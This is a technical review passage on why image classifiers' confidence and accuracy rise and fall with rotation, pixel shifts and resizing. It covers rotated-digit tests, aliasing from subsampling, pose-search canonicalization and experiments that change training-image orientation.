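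The rotated-digit test in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) is based on the expectation that a reliable model should become more uncertain as the digits turn further and accuracy falls. This standard is wrong for a half turn, because an upside-down 0 is still a 0, and a classifier that recognises it with high confidence is right to do so.

In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) found the effect in the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had published. For each image, they formed the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent. The set contains one class if that class has 96 percent, and three if the leading classes have 60, 30 and 6 percent, so a smaller set means a more concentrated prediction. They also measured coverage, which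 is how often the set contains the correct digit.

Coverage fell as the digits turned. After about 120 degrees it rose again and the prediction sets became smaller. Kompa and colleagues attribute this to digits such as 0 and 8 that look the same after a half turn. They didn't test this explanation by analyzing each digit separately, but the two changes together support it, because growing confidence in wrong answers would have shrunk the sets without making them include the correct digit more often. Kompa and colleagues don't mention the sets narrowing earlier, around 90 degrees, so the MNIST averages show no obvious equivalent of the rise on Fashion-MNIST.

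At 180 degrees the digits 6 and 9 also turn into each other, which is why Schmidt and Stober removed the 9 from their MNIST experiments. Removing one digit of the pair is enough, because the classifier then has no class 9 to assign to an upside-down 6, and the test set has no 9s that could be mistaken for a 6. The digits 0, 1 and 8 remain and look much the same upside down, so an average confidence curve may still legitimately rise at 180 degrees.

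### Accuracy and confidence on photographs

Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Efficient rotation invariance in deep neural networks through artificial mental rotation*, measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs at every two degrees of rotation. They used eight convolutional networks and one vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. They trained each network from scratch twice, once on upright photographs and once on randomly rotated ones.

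| Average accuracy | Eight convolutional networks | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Upright training, upright test | 73.5% | 69.1% |
| Upright training, all test angles | 50.6% | 45.9% |
| Rotated training, all test angles | 65.7% | 50.3% |

Tuggener and colleagues publish the values at individual angles as polar plots and describe their shape. For models trained on upright images, accuracy is highest at 0 degrees, falls equally in both directions, and is lowest at 135 and 225 degrees, so it must be higher at 180 degrees than at either of those angles. They mention no separate peak at 90 degrees. The symmetry between the two directions is expected from the mirror argument, since most photographs remain plausible when mirrored.

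Training on rotated photographs made accuracy nearly independent of the rotation angle. For the three ResNet convolutional networks, accuracy was 67.4 percent on upright test images and 66.4 percent averaged over all angles. After training on upright photographs, these figures were 74.6 and 50.7 percent, so training on rotated photographs lowered accuracy on upright images by about seven points. Tuggener and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to less efficient learning, because the networks have to learn many appearances of each object in the same training time.

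The fall was much steeper on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs. Average accuracy dropped from 86.7 percent on upright cars to 16.5 percent over all angles, and the networks failed almost completely beyond 20 degrees. On Oxford Pet, a dataset of cat and dog photographs, it dropped only from 74.1 to 48.3 percent. Tuggener and colleagues suggest that this is because cars nearly always appear upright in photographs, while animals vary more in posture. The results fit that explanation, but the two datasets also differ in classes and size.

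Accuracy measures how often the correct class ranks first, whatever its probability. Its recovery between 135 and 180 degrees shows that the correct class ranks first again on some photographs. Average confidence may well rise there too, but it doesn't have to. Confidence can also peak between 0 and 135 degrees while accuracy falls, because a peak for a wrong class, like the one in the two-detector example, leaves accuracy low. For the same reason, confidence may still vary with angle after training on rotated images, even though the accuracy curve is flat.

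Some measurements do show better accuracy at 90 degrees than at nearby angles. *k∗ Distribution* (2023), a work on how networks group images internally, lists accuracies for six classes of rotated objects:

| Class | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 48.75% | 27.50% | 50.00% |
| Bicycle | 71.25% | 42.50% | 85.00% |
| Car | 63.75% | 13.75% | 28.75% |
| Dog | 65.00% | 48.75% | 77.50% |
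| Elephant | 46.25% | 25.00% | 65.00% |
| Truck | 67.50% | 16.25% | 57.50% |

The networks' average accuracy fell from 60.4 percent at 30 degrees to 29.0 percent at 60 degrees, then returned to 60.6 percent at 90 degrees. Accuracy rose between 60 and 90 degrees for all six classes. At 180 degrees, it was higher still for airplanes (90.00 percent), bicycles (86.25 percent) and cars (68.75 percent).

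Actual confidence values for rotated photographs are scarcer. The security firm Kudelski Security's *Fooling Neural Networks with Rotation*, a blog post, gives them for one picture of a hat and five networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Upright | On its side | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | cowboy hat, 0.75 | holster, 0.39 | buckle, 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 | cowboy hat, 0.73 | holster, 0.48 | loafer, 0.42 |
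| AlexNet | cowboy hat, 0.69 | cowboy hat, 0.44 | cowboy hat, 0.48 |
| DenseNet | cowboy hat, 0.53 | holster, 0.64 | holster, 0.76 |
| Inception | cowboy hat, 1.00 | breastplate, 0.43 | clog, 0.30 |

Four of the networks were most confident when the hat was upright. DenseNet was more confident in "holster" than it had been in the correct answer, so choosing the pose with the highest confidence would have left the hat upside down. One picture in three poses can't show the shape of the curve or how often this happens.

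No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a confidence-by-angle curve for the large pretrained encoders now in common use, though one may exist in an appendix or code repository. Results from much smaller or older networks are a poor substitute because a large encoder has processed many more images in unusual poses, which could flatten the curve, although photographs from the internet still have a strong upright bias. Other recent work shows the effect of a bad curve only in the results of a search. Li and colleagues found that their orientation search made decision trees worse at measuring upright digits. They saw the same pattern in digit recognition, with large gains at extreme rotations and losses at 0 degrees.

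### Blur and empty corners

Confidence may recover at right angles partly because only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees avoid both blur from resampling and empty corners. Blur and empty corners depend on the angle in different ways, which helps to tell their effects apart.

The weights in bilinear interpolation show how quickly the blur sets in. If a new pixel lies a fraction $a$ of the way across and $b$ of the way down between the four old ones, their weights are $(1-a)(1-b)$, $a(1-b)$, $(1-a)b$ and $ab$. For independent noise in the old pixels, the share of the variance that survives is the sum of the squared weights:

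$$\big[(1-a)^2+a^2\big]\,\big[(1-b)^2+b^2\big]$$

At a quarter turn, the fractions $a$ and $b$ are zero everywhere and all the variance remains. At most other angles, they spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across the image, and on average $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}$, or 44 percent, of the variance remains. The blur is therefore about the same at 30 degrees as at 45, and it reaches roughly this level after a small rotation. In a Fashion-MNIST picture, which is 28 pixels wide, a turn of 5 degrees moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by a little over one pixel, enough to spread the fractions widely. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, 1 degree is enough. If blur alone lowered the confidence, the curve would show a narrow spike at 90 degrees rather than a gradual rise from 60.

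Empty corners produce a broader effect. For a square image turned by $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees within a frame of the same size, the empty share of the frame is

$$1-\tan\frac{\theta}{2}-\tan\Big(45^\circ-\frac{\theta}{2}\Big)$$

Rotating a square image inside a fixed frame leaves empty corners, which cover 7 percent of the frame at 10 degrees, 15 percent at 30 and 17 percent at 45, then shrink symmetrically to zero at 90. An equal share of the original picture leaves the frame. On Fashion-MNIST, a sleeve that reaches into a corner disappears at 45 degrees and returns at 90. This loss could contribute to a gradual rise in confidence, and Schmidt and Stober describe no control for it in their Fashion-MNIST curve. Blur is a less likely cause because it would produce a narrow spike at 90 degrees, which would look like a slope only if their angles were far apart. Their default of 17 settings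 would space the angles about 11 degrees apart over a half circle, which is far enough to have this effect.

Tuggener and colleagues masked the corners of every image, in training and testing, leaving only a central circle. The circle keeps the same content at every angle, but the mask doesn't remove the blur that rotation causes. Two remedies from Lindner and colleagues would address the blur: interpolating the upright images as well, and rotating sketches as pen strokes. None of the rotation curves described above was measured with either remedy.

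Tuggener and colleagues also tested physical rotation. They printed seven ImageNet pictures and photographed each print at twelve angles, 30 degrees apart. The camera recorded every angle in the same way, so software interpolation could not give right angles an advantage. A standard ResNet-50 classified 57 percent of the 84 photographs correctly, close to its average of 53.7 percent on digitally rotated images. In the two examples shown in full, the network recognised a bell only when it was upright, and a dog at all angles except those between 150 and 240 degrees. Rotation therefore causes errors even without resampling. The results don't show whether confidence peaks at right angles, because Tuggener and colleagues report only whether each photograph was classified correctly.

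The fall from 60.4 percent at 30 degrees to 29.0 percent at 60 degrees in *k∗ Distribution* must come almost entirely from the pose, because images at the two angles have equally large empty corners and practically the same blur. Turning an image by 60 degrees has the same effect as turning it by 30 degrees the other way and then making a quarter turn, which adds no blur.

The recovery from 60 to 90 degrees is harder to interpret, because the image also regains its sharpness and its corners. If the loss of sharpness and corners lowers accuracy by as many points near 90 degrees as near 0, these side effects can account for no more of the recovery than the loss between 0 and 30 degrees, which is at most 100 percent minus the accuracy at 30. For bicycles this limit is 28.75 points but accuracy rose by 42.50, and for trucks the limit is 32.50 points but accuracy rose by 41.25. The sideways pose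 itself seems to have helped in these two classes. For the other four, the side effects could in principle explain the whole recovery. The accuracies move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 images per class, so even the bicycle and truck results are only suggestive. Blur may also do more harm when the pose is already unfamiliar, which would weaken the argument.

### Peaks at right angles in rotation detectors

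Networks trained to recognise whether a picture is upright provide a further check on the edge explanation. In a search for the canonical pose, such a network's score plays the same role as an object classifier's confidence. Boominathan, Srinivas and Babu (2016), in *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images*, trained one on 5,000 photographs of places and 25,000 randomly rotated copies. A score near 0 meant upright and one near 1 meant rotated. They cropped all pictures to circles, then plotted the median score of 600 other photographs at 36 angles.

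The score was lowest at 0 degrees, as intended. In a second version of the network, for which Boominathan and colleagues also labelled pictures within 10 degrees of upright as upright, the score dipped again at 90 degrees in both directions and at 180. When they used this network to straighten pictures that had started at a right angle, the pictures it failed to straighten mostly ended up at another right angle. They thought it plausible that the network had learnt a preference for horizontal and vertical lines, since upright scenes contain level ground and vertical buildings or trees. Schmidt and Stober gave a similar explanation eight years later. Neither group tested its explanation, and Boominathan and colleagues noted that theirs failed to explain a similar pattern in their image-retrieval results.

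A simpler detector that used histograms of edge directions instead of a neural network supports the idea a little. It straightened pictures that started at 90 or 180 degrees almost as well as the networks did, but it did no better than chance for other starting angles.

Blur, which the circular crops don't remove, is another possible explanation. Interpolation had blurred nearly all the rotated pictures in the training data, but not the 5,000 originals. A detector could therefore have learnt to treat sharp pictures as upright, including those at 90 and 180 degrees, which are as sharp as those at 0. The second version of the network should have relied on sharpness less, since some of its upright examples were blurred, yet its dips were deeper. Sharpness was still a useful clue, though, because only about 1,400 of the 25,000 random rotations would have fallen within 10 degrees of upright.

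*Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) gives better evidence that the content of a picture can cause errors of a quarter turn. It used ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network, to estimate the angle of a photograph directly from a single view. Of 5,150 estimates, 97.3 percent were less than 10 degrees off, 0.9 percent were off by about 90 degrees, and 0.6 percent were off by at least 170. The last two groups make up 55 percent of the failures, meaning errors of 10 degrees or more. If the failures had been spread evenly over the possible errors, these groups would have made up about 18 percent.

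These errors were slightly less common in photographs rotated to near a right angle (2.0 percent) than in the rest (2.9 percent), so the network mistaking sharpness for uprightness can't be the main explanation. The errors typically occurred on close-ups and symmetrical scenes, where the network found a plausible axis but chose the wrong end of it or a direction perpendicular to it. For such pictures, part of a rise in confidence at 90 or 180 degrees may reflect a real ambiguity in the image. A fair count of spurious peaks would have to exclude them, much as Schmidt and Stober excluded the digit 9.

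## Measurements under shifts, resizing and combined transformations

### Resizing until the object vanishes

Resizing can also raise confidence. Schmidt and Stober found that the energy and dropout scores of their Fashion-MNIST network rose again when they enlarged the clothes until the picture pixelated, and when they shrank them until they disappeared. They mention these rises in one sentence and don't report how large they were.

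The black filling around the shrunken picture partly explains why scores rise as clothes vanish. Every garment ends up as the same black image, so every score curve ends at the same value. Training doesn't fix that value, because no training picture is entirely black. If the network happens to score black higher than a shirt at a quarter of its usual size, the curve has to rise at the end. Averaging over the test set can't remove this rise, because all the curves share the endpoint. No clothing label is correct for a black image, so high confidence there is always an error.

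Strong enlargement instead fills the frame with a few original pixels from the middle of a shirt, so fabric replaces the black background. The extra brightness may lengthen the feature vector, much as higher contrast does, but Schmidt and Stober didn't test this.

Moderate resizing seems to disturb networks less than rotation does, at least on photographs. When Schmidt and Stober rotated a picture of a cab pasted onto a mountain view, the predicted class changed often. At one of the two rotations their search kept, the prediction stayed "cab" over almost the whole range of sizes. One picture is weak evidence, but the result fits the fact that ImageNet photographs show objects at many sizes and mostly in one orientation.

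### Jumps after a shift of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018) had earlier found much finer irregularities. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, they plotted the probability of the correct class while they moved or enlarged an object by one pixel at a time. The curves were jagged. A change too small for a person to see made the probability collapse, and the probability could recover a few pixels later.

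To find out how common such jumps are, they tested 1,000 random ImageNet pictures on several convolutional networks. In one test, they shrank each picture to about 100 pixels, placed it in a black frame 224 pixels wide, and moved it by one pixel. The answer of one version of ResNet-50 changed for 29 percent of the pictures, and the probability of its original answer changed by 9 percentage points on average. When they instead cropped the pictures as in training and moved the crop by one pixel, the answer changed for 14 percent of the pictures, and the probability changed by 6 points on average.

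Moving a picture inside a black frame copies every pixel value unchanged to a neighbouring position, so interpolation can't explain these jumps. Enlarging it from 100 to 101 pixels recomputes every value, so part of the effect of resizing may be a resampling artefact.

Many of the rises on these jagged curves meet the definition of a spurious peak. Unlike the broad rise at 90 degrees on Fashion-MNIST, they are narrow and occur at different positions in different pictures, so averaging over a test set largely hides them.

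### How subsampling makes the position matter

A convolutional layer slides the same filters over the whole picture, so shifting the picture by one pixel shifts the layer's responses by one pixel and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Most networks then save computation by subsampling, which keeps only every second value, so a one-pixel shift can change which values are kept.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, explains it with a max-pooling layer, which outputs the larger value of each neighbouring pair, and a row of eight pixels: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the end of the row is joined to its beginning, the maxima across all positions are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping every second value gives one of two results, depending on whether the row has moved by an even or odd number of pixels. The last line of the table is an addition to Zhang's example.

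| Step | Even shift | Odd shift |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every second maximum | 0, 1, 0, 1 (sum 2) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (sum 4) |
| Blur the maxima first, then keep every second value | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 (sum 3) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 (sum 3) |
| Subtract 0.8 from the blurred values and set negatives to zero | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 (sum 0.4) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) |

Many networks average the last layer's responses over all positions before computing the logits. In the first line of the table, a one-pixel shift would double that average and abruptly change any logit that depends on it.

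With each further subsampling step, fewer shifts leave a network's responses exactly unchanged. Zhang examined a VGG network with five such steps on CIFAR-10. After the first step, only shifts by multiples of 2 pixels leave the responses unchanged, and each later step doubles that number. After five steps it is 32, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image. Azulay and Weiss give a subsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so only one in 3,600 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift leaves its output exactly unchanged.

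### What blurring corrects

The loss of information in subsampling is called aliasing. Fine detail that falls between the sampled points either disappears or looks like coarser detail. The standard remedy in signal processing, anti-aliasing, is to blur before subsampling. Azulay and Weiss show why this should help. Let $r(x)$ be a filter's response at position $x$, and suppose it is smooth enough that the responses at the sampled points $x_i$ determine all the others through a fixed interpolation formula with weights $B$. Then

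$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is a constant. The sum on the left doesn't change when the picture moves, so the sum over the sampled points doesn't either. The condition holds if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the response. In the second line of the table, blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ makes the two sums equal.

Zhang inserted such blurring into several standard networks and retrained them. In selected examples, the probability of the correct class then varied much less as the picture moved. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with the strongest blur gave two shifted versions of a picture the same class 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter, although one might expect blurring to destroy useful detail.

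Azulay and Weiss then tested Zhang's networks themselves and found only a modest improvement. With small pictures in a frame, a shift of one pixel still changed the answer about 15 percent of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps between layers, which can create new fine detail after the blur. In the last line of the table, for example, a ReLU unit that first subtracts 0.8 makes the sums differ again. Blurring therefore can't guarantee a smooth curve, and how well it works depends on the weights the network has learnt.

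They also trained a network without any subsampling on CIFAR-10. Its output didn't change at all when the picture moved, even for pictures shrunk to sizes that weren't in the training data, and its accuracy was about the same as that of a similar network with subsampling, roughly 80 percent. Removing the suspected cause of the jumps removed the effect, so their cause is better established than that of the rise at 90 degrees. Avoiding subsampling would take too much computation for large photographs.

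### Why training doesn't smooth the curve

The networks were trained on randomly shifted crops, so they could have learnt to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks did learn this, but only for pictures that resemble the training set. Photographer's bias in ImageNet extends to position and size. For example, nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face.

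To test the idea, Azulay and Weiss used the features of a ResNet-50 to measure how similar each test picture was to its ten nearest training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but it changed the answer nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical, even though all the pictures were cropped as in training. Size had a similar effect. The answer changed about 10 percent of the time for framed pictures close to the size the network expected, and about 30 percent of the time at a size of 100 pixels.

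A strongly rotated or shrunken picture is also atypical. Its score probably depends more on exact pixel position than an upright picture's does, so the score curve would get rougher further from the canonical pose. A search that tries many poses far from that pose has more chances to hit a narrow peak.

### Newer networks under small shifts

Later designs can remove the dependence on position under idealised conditions. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a sampling method called APS, which chooses which points to sample based on the image instead of fixing them in advance. It makes the classification exactly independent of cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture re-enter on the other. But when a real camera moves, some content leaves the frame and new content enters.

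Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested such realistic shifts. For 11 percent of pictures, a one-pixel shift was enough to fool models designed for cyclic shifts. It also significantly changed the features that large pretrained encoders such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2 computed for about 40 percent of test pictures, so training on billions of pictures has not made encoders insensitive to small shifts. Confidence may change less than features do. Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that reduced the share of pictures on which a one-pixel shift could fool a model to less than 5 percent, but lowered accuracy by about 1 percent.

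Vision transformers subsample too, because they turn each patch, often 16 pixels wide, into a single vector. A small shift therefore changes the content of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compared several transformers by their accuracy under the most damaging shift in a given range. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the shift moved content out of the frame, but under shifts by fractions of a pixel it did better than three designs that combine transformers with ideas from convolutional networks. The paper's own transformer, redesigned to avoid aliasing, was more robust than all of them in both tests. The comparison networks date from 2020 and 2021. The results are accuracies, so they don't show how confidence changes from one pixel of shift to the next.

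### Rotation and shift together

Searching several transformations at once brings out errors that averages hide. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, looked for combinations of rotation and shift that made a network misclassify a picture. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. Within these limits, they compared three searches:

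- a grid search over all combinations of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 in total
- a choice of the worst of ten random combinations
- a gradient search, which started from a random combination and took 200 small steps in the direction that most increased the loss

The table shows the accuracy of networks with standard training. A lower figure means that the search found more errors.

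| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The MNIST network classified 94 percent of digits correctly after a random transformation, but for almost three quarters of digits, at least one of the 775 combinations of angle and shift caused an error. Average accuracy over random transformations would therefore greatly overstate the network's reliability.

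On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random combination of rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues explain this by plotting the loss of individual images against rotation and shift. The plots show many low local maxima, and a gradient search climbs to the nearest one and stops. The MNIST plots had fewer maxima but large flat areas, where the gradient is of little use. A grid search doesn't depend on the shape of the surface, and it is feasible with only three parameters.

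A high loss means only that the correct class has a low probability, so the network may be unsure rather than confident in a wrong class. But a loss surface with several maxima has lower points between them, where the correct class regains probability. The plots of individual ImageNet pictures agree with this, since the angles at which a network failed did not form one continuous range. Within 30 degrees of upright, it could misclassify a picture at one angle and recognise it again at a larger one.

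These failures occur even when no image content is lost. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with a wide black margin, so that nothing left the frame, and grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 percent on ImageNet. Bilinear interpolation still blurs these pictures, which may account for some of the errors.

Training on pictures randomly rotated and shifted within the same range raised accuracy under grid search to 95.8 percent on MNIST and 58.9 percent on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9 percent on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised ImageNet accuracy to 52.8 percent. A network for photographs can therefore still fail at many isolated poses even when its training data cover the whole range.

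### Score surfaces for a handwritten character

The same kind of surface makes it hard to search for a canonical pose. Lindner and colleagues took one random picture from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, and computed several OOD scores while varying its rotation and one of its shear factors and keeping the other three transformation parameters fixed. Even with only two parameters varying, there were many local minima. The scores mostly agreed on which poses were bad but differed much more on which were best.

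Different settings in this slice correspond to different geometric transformations, because no rotation can undo a shear. Two minima therefore correspond to two different images, unless the character has a symmetry. But the plots cover only one character and show percentile ranks instead of raw scores. Ranks preserve the order of the poses but not the size of the differences between them, so a ripple can look like a deep valley. Some of the ripples may also come from interpolation.

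Some nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance from a picture's features to those of training pictures in the predicted class. These scores can also jump when a small rotation hardly moves the features but changes the predicted class, because the score then uses a different set of training pictures.

Lindner and colleagues also overlaid the region where the classifier answered correctly. A search succeeds if it ends anywhere in this region, even if it misses the exact upright pose. They conclude that the most useful shape for a score is a broad valley inside the region, with no competing valley elsewhere. A search limited to sixty evaluations may miss a narrow valley, even a deeper one.

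### Searches without limits

Rotation repeats after 360 degrees, but scaling and shearing have no natural limit. A search over them needs either fixed limits or a score that keeps it from moving toward ever more extreme values. Mathematicians call a score coercive if it grows without limit as the parameters become more extreme in any direction, which means its lowest point must lie within some bounded region.

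Lindner and colleagues tested how much it matters to limit the transformations, using MNIST digits with added margins. They ran simulated annealing, a search that takes random steps and sometimes accepts a worse score to escape a local minimum, with and without these limits. They compared the energy score with a nearest-neighbour score, the distance in feature space to the three closest training pictures.

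Removing the limits lowered accuracy for both scores. Part of the loss could have come from spreading few trials over a larger space, so Lindner and colleagues repeated the test with 480 evaluations per picture. The nearest-neighbour score was then only slightly less accurate without limits, but the energy score still lost much more accuracy. They infer that energy probably isn't coercive.

Neither score can increase without limit as a digit shrinks, because the image eventually turns black and any ordinary score gives a black image a single finite value. The nearest-neighbour score in this test also used cosine distance, which can never exceed 2. In practice, extreme pictures only need to score worse than the upright digit. Energy may fail to ensure this because, unlike cosine distance, it depends on the length of the feature vector, so a bright, strongly enlarged stroke can have low energy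 without resembling any digit. This explanation would fit the rises that Schmidt and Stober saw at extreme sizes, although Lindner and colleagues don't report which pictures the unlimited search chose.

A second test suggests that even finite limits can be too wide. It used the energy score and a random search of 60 evaluations on MNIST. Accuracy was lower when the search range was wide enough to undo every transformation exactly than when it was restricted to milder scaling and shearing. False minima at the extremes are a likely reason, but the wider range also left larger gaps between the sampled poses.

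### When the search can move to another object

Shifting adds a further problem because it can bring a different part of the scene to the centre. Schmidt and Stober tested their pose search on SI-Location, a set of synthetic pictures in which ImageNet objects appear at arbitrary positions on various backgrounds. The search lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer from 33.3 to 29.7 percent. It also lowered the accuracy of two convolutional networks, EfficientNet from 15.7 to 11.4 percent and ConvNeXt from 32.1 to 31.6 percent.

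They attribute the loss to the combination of shifting and scaling. The classifiers respond best to a large object in the centre, and the search can produce one by zooming in on any part of the background that resembles a known class. The score doesn't indicate which object the dataset's label refers to. In the example of the pizza by the lake, "lakeside" led from the first step, and "drilling platform" replaced the correct answer, "pizza".

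The accuracy over five guesses supports this account. For the vision transformer, the share of pictures with the correct class among the five most probable fell from 52.2 percent before the search to 45.0 percent after it. If the search had only moved "lakeside" ahead of "pizza", the correct class should usually have remained among those five. On the companion test with objects of different sizes, the share hardly changed, from 77.5 to 77.7 percent. Many of the pasted objects may have become too small or left the frame, though Schmidt and Stober don't count how often this happened.

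Whether such a peak is spurious depends on the view the search returns. If the lake fills the frame and the pizza is gone, "lakeside" is correct for that view and the confidence is justified. The transformation has changed the correct label, as a half turn changes a 6 into a 9. "Drilling platform" is probably a spurious peak, unless the background contains something like one. A fair check would show people only the selected view and ask them to name its main object. Schmidt and Stober did not run this check, so the fall of 3.6 points mixes false recognitions with correct recognitions of objects other than the labelled one.

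Both are failures for canonicalization. The method assumes that every version of a picture has the same label, but a search that can shift and enlarge a scene with several objects breaks this assumption. Each object has its own canonical pose, and even a perfect score would not determine which pose to choose.

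## Experiments that change the training data

If the shared pose of the training images causes the peak at 90 degrees, retraining the network on images in a different pose should move the peak. Schmidt and Stober proposed this cause for Fashion-MNIST in *Tilt your Head* but didn't retrain their network to check. It is unclear whether anyone else has done so since. The experiment would take little compute, because the network is tiny and trains for only five epochs.

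### What a causal test would need

Rotating every training garment by the same angle would separate the effect of the data from that of the pixel grid. If the garments were rotated by 30 degrees and their alignment causes the second peak, it should appear at 120 degrees, which is 90 degrees from the new training pose. If blur and empty corners cause the peak, it should stay at 90 degrees, because they depend only on the grid. Rotating the garments by 90 degrees would not distinguish the two causes, since under both explanations, peaks would appear at 0 and 90 degrees.

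A peak at 120 degrees would still not prove that horizontal-edge detectors are responsible, because any effect that depends on the angle between the test pose and the training pose would move with the data. A more specific test would turn only the shoes by 45 degrees in the training data and leave the other clothes upright. Horizontal edges would then be weaker evidence for shoes, so the peak for sideways trousers should move or shrink, even though the training images of trousers had not changed. In the two-detector example, a change of this kind moved the confidence peak from 90 to 73 degrees and removed the dip in energy. Experimenters should therefore look for any change in the confidence and energy curves, not a shift of exactly 45 degrees.

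Rotating each garment by its own random angle would reveal less. The peak would probably disappear, but almost any explanation predicts that, because the training data would then include every orientation. A fair comparison would also interpolate the upright images as much as the rotated ones, and train several networks on each version of the data, because the random starting weights may change the curve.

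Training data can control where a network is overconfident, at least for contrast and noise. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a network trained on data in which both contrast and noise varied. The network was more confident when both were high, although it was no more accurate. Training with a fixed ratio of contrast to noise removed this bias, and training with fixed contrast and varying noise reversed it.

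### Turning ImageNet by 22.5 and 45 degrees

The nearest experiment with poses is in Henderson and Serences (2021), *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*. They trained twelve copies of the convolutional network VGG-16 on ImageNet, with four copies on upright photographs, four on photographs rotated counterclockwise by 22.5 degrees, and four on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. Each photograph faded to grey towards the edge of a circle so that the frame would not add horizontal and vertical edges.

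They then measured how well each layer distinguished small changes in the direction of edges. The test images were photographs filtered to keep only edges close to one direction, with 48 images for each of 180 directions. The measure, called Fisher information, is

$$F(\theta)=\sum_i\frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)}$$

where $f_i(\theta)$ is the average response of unit $i$ to edges at angle $\theta$, $f_i'$ is its slope, and $v_i$ is the variance of the response between images with the same edge direction. A unit contributes most where its response changes steeply and reliably. At the direction to which it responds most strongly, the slope is zero and it contributes nothing.

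In the networks trained on upright photographs, the Fisher information of the middle and deep layers was highest near vertical and horizontal. In the networks trained on photographs rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees, the peaks moved by the same angle, and so did the directions that most units preferred. The 22.5-degree result is the most convincing, because a square pixel grid has special directions along its sides and diagonals but none at 22.5 degrees.

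The training data don't fully explain the preference for vertical and horizontal, because untrained networks also had a weak one in their last layers, which must come from the architecture or the pixel grid. In a standard pretrained VGG-16, the preference in the deepest layer was more than five times as strong. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* reports that three networks trained on ImageNet had patterns of sensitivity similar to those of humans, so the effect is probably not limited to the networks that Henderson and Serences trained.

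Fisher information doesn't measure confidence, however. High values near 90 degrees mean that the features change quickly there, which could produce either a narrow peak or a narrow trough in the score curve. In the deep layers, Fisher information was highest about 5 degrees to either side of the common directions and dipped at those directions, where many units respond most strongly.

The preferred directions of the units are more directly relevant to the Fashion-MNIST peak. When an object with mostly horizontal and vertical edges turns by 45 degrees, its edges fall between the directions that most units prefer, and at 90 degrees they line up with those directions again. This supports the edge explanation's first claim, that training on aligned images leaves a network with many detectors that a quarter turn can reactivate. Its second claim, that these detectors then raise the logit of some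 class, is untested.

The amount of training may also matter. Henderson and Serences found pronounced peaks after 50,000 of 400,000 training steps. Their overall measure of the bias was highest at about 100,000 steps and then declined. A test on Fashion-MNIST should therefore measure the score curve at several stages of training, since the effect might be unusually strong after five epochs.

### Accuracy against a training angle

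Yan, Saranchuk and Guerzhoy (2025) produced 256 curves of accuracy against rotation angle in *Response Patterns to Rotation Angle in a Rotation Pretext Task Vary Across Datasets and Architectures*. They used contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. The training task included a rotation by a fixed angle, and each point on a curve comes from an encoder trained with a different angle. The test images are not rotated by that angle, and the curves therefore differ from score curves, which each come from a single trained network.

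The experiments combined eight encoder architectures with two contrastive methods and 16 datasets, and varied the angle in steps of 0.1 degrees. If every combination was trained at every angle, that makes about 920,000 training runs, so each run was presumably short. Every curve had its own periodic pattern. A simple classifier could identify the dataset and the combination of encoder and method with high accuracy from a curve alone.

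The pixel grid should produce some periodicity, but it doesn't easily explain why the patterns differ between datasets. Yan and colleagues also tried to explain the patterns with histograms of edge directions in the images, without success. This gives some reason to doubt the edge explanation of the Fashion-MNIST peak but doesn't refute it, because a histogram records which edges an image contains but not which classes a trained network associates with them. The differences between architectures also suggest that retraining one network would not settle the question for all others.

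### Re-aligning the training images

In most collections of photographs, the objects don't share exactly one pose. Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, examine what this does to a canonicalizer, here a separate network trained to estimate how far an image is turned. For an image $x$ and a rotation $g$, the canonicalizer computes a score $s(g,x)$. The rotation with the lowest score is its estimate, and the scores also define probabilities:

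$$p(g\mid x)\propto e^{-s(g,x)}$$

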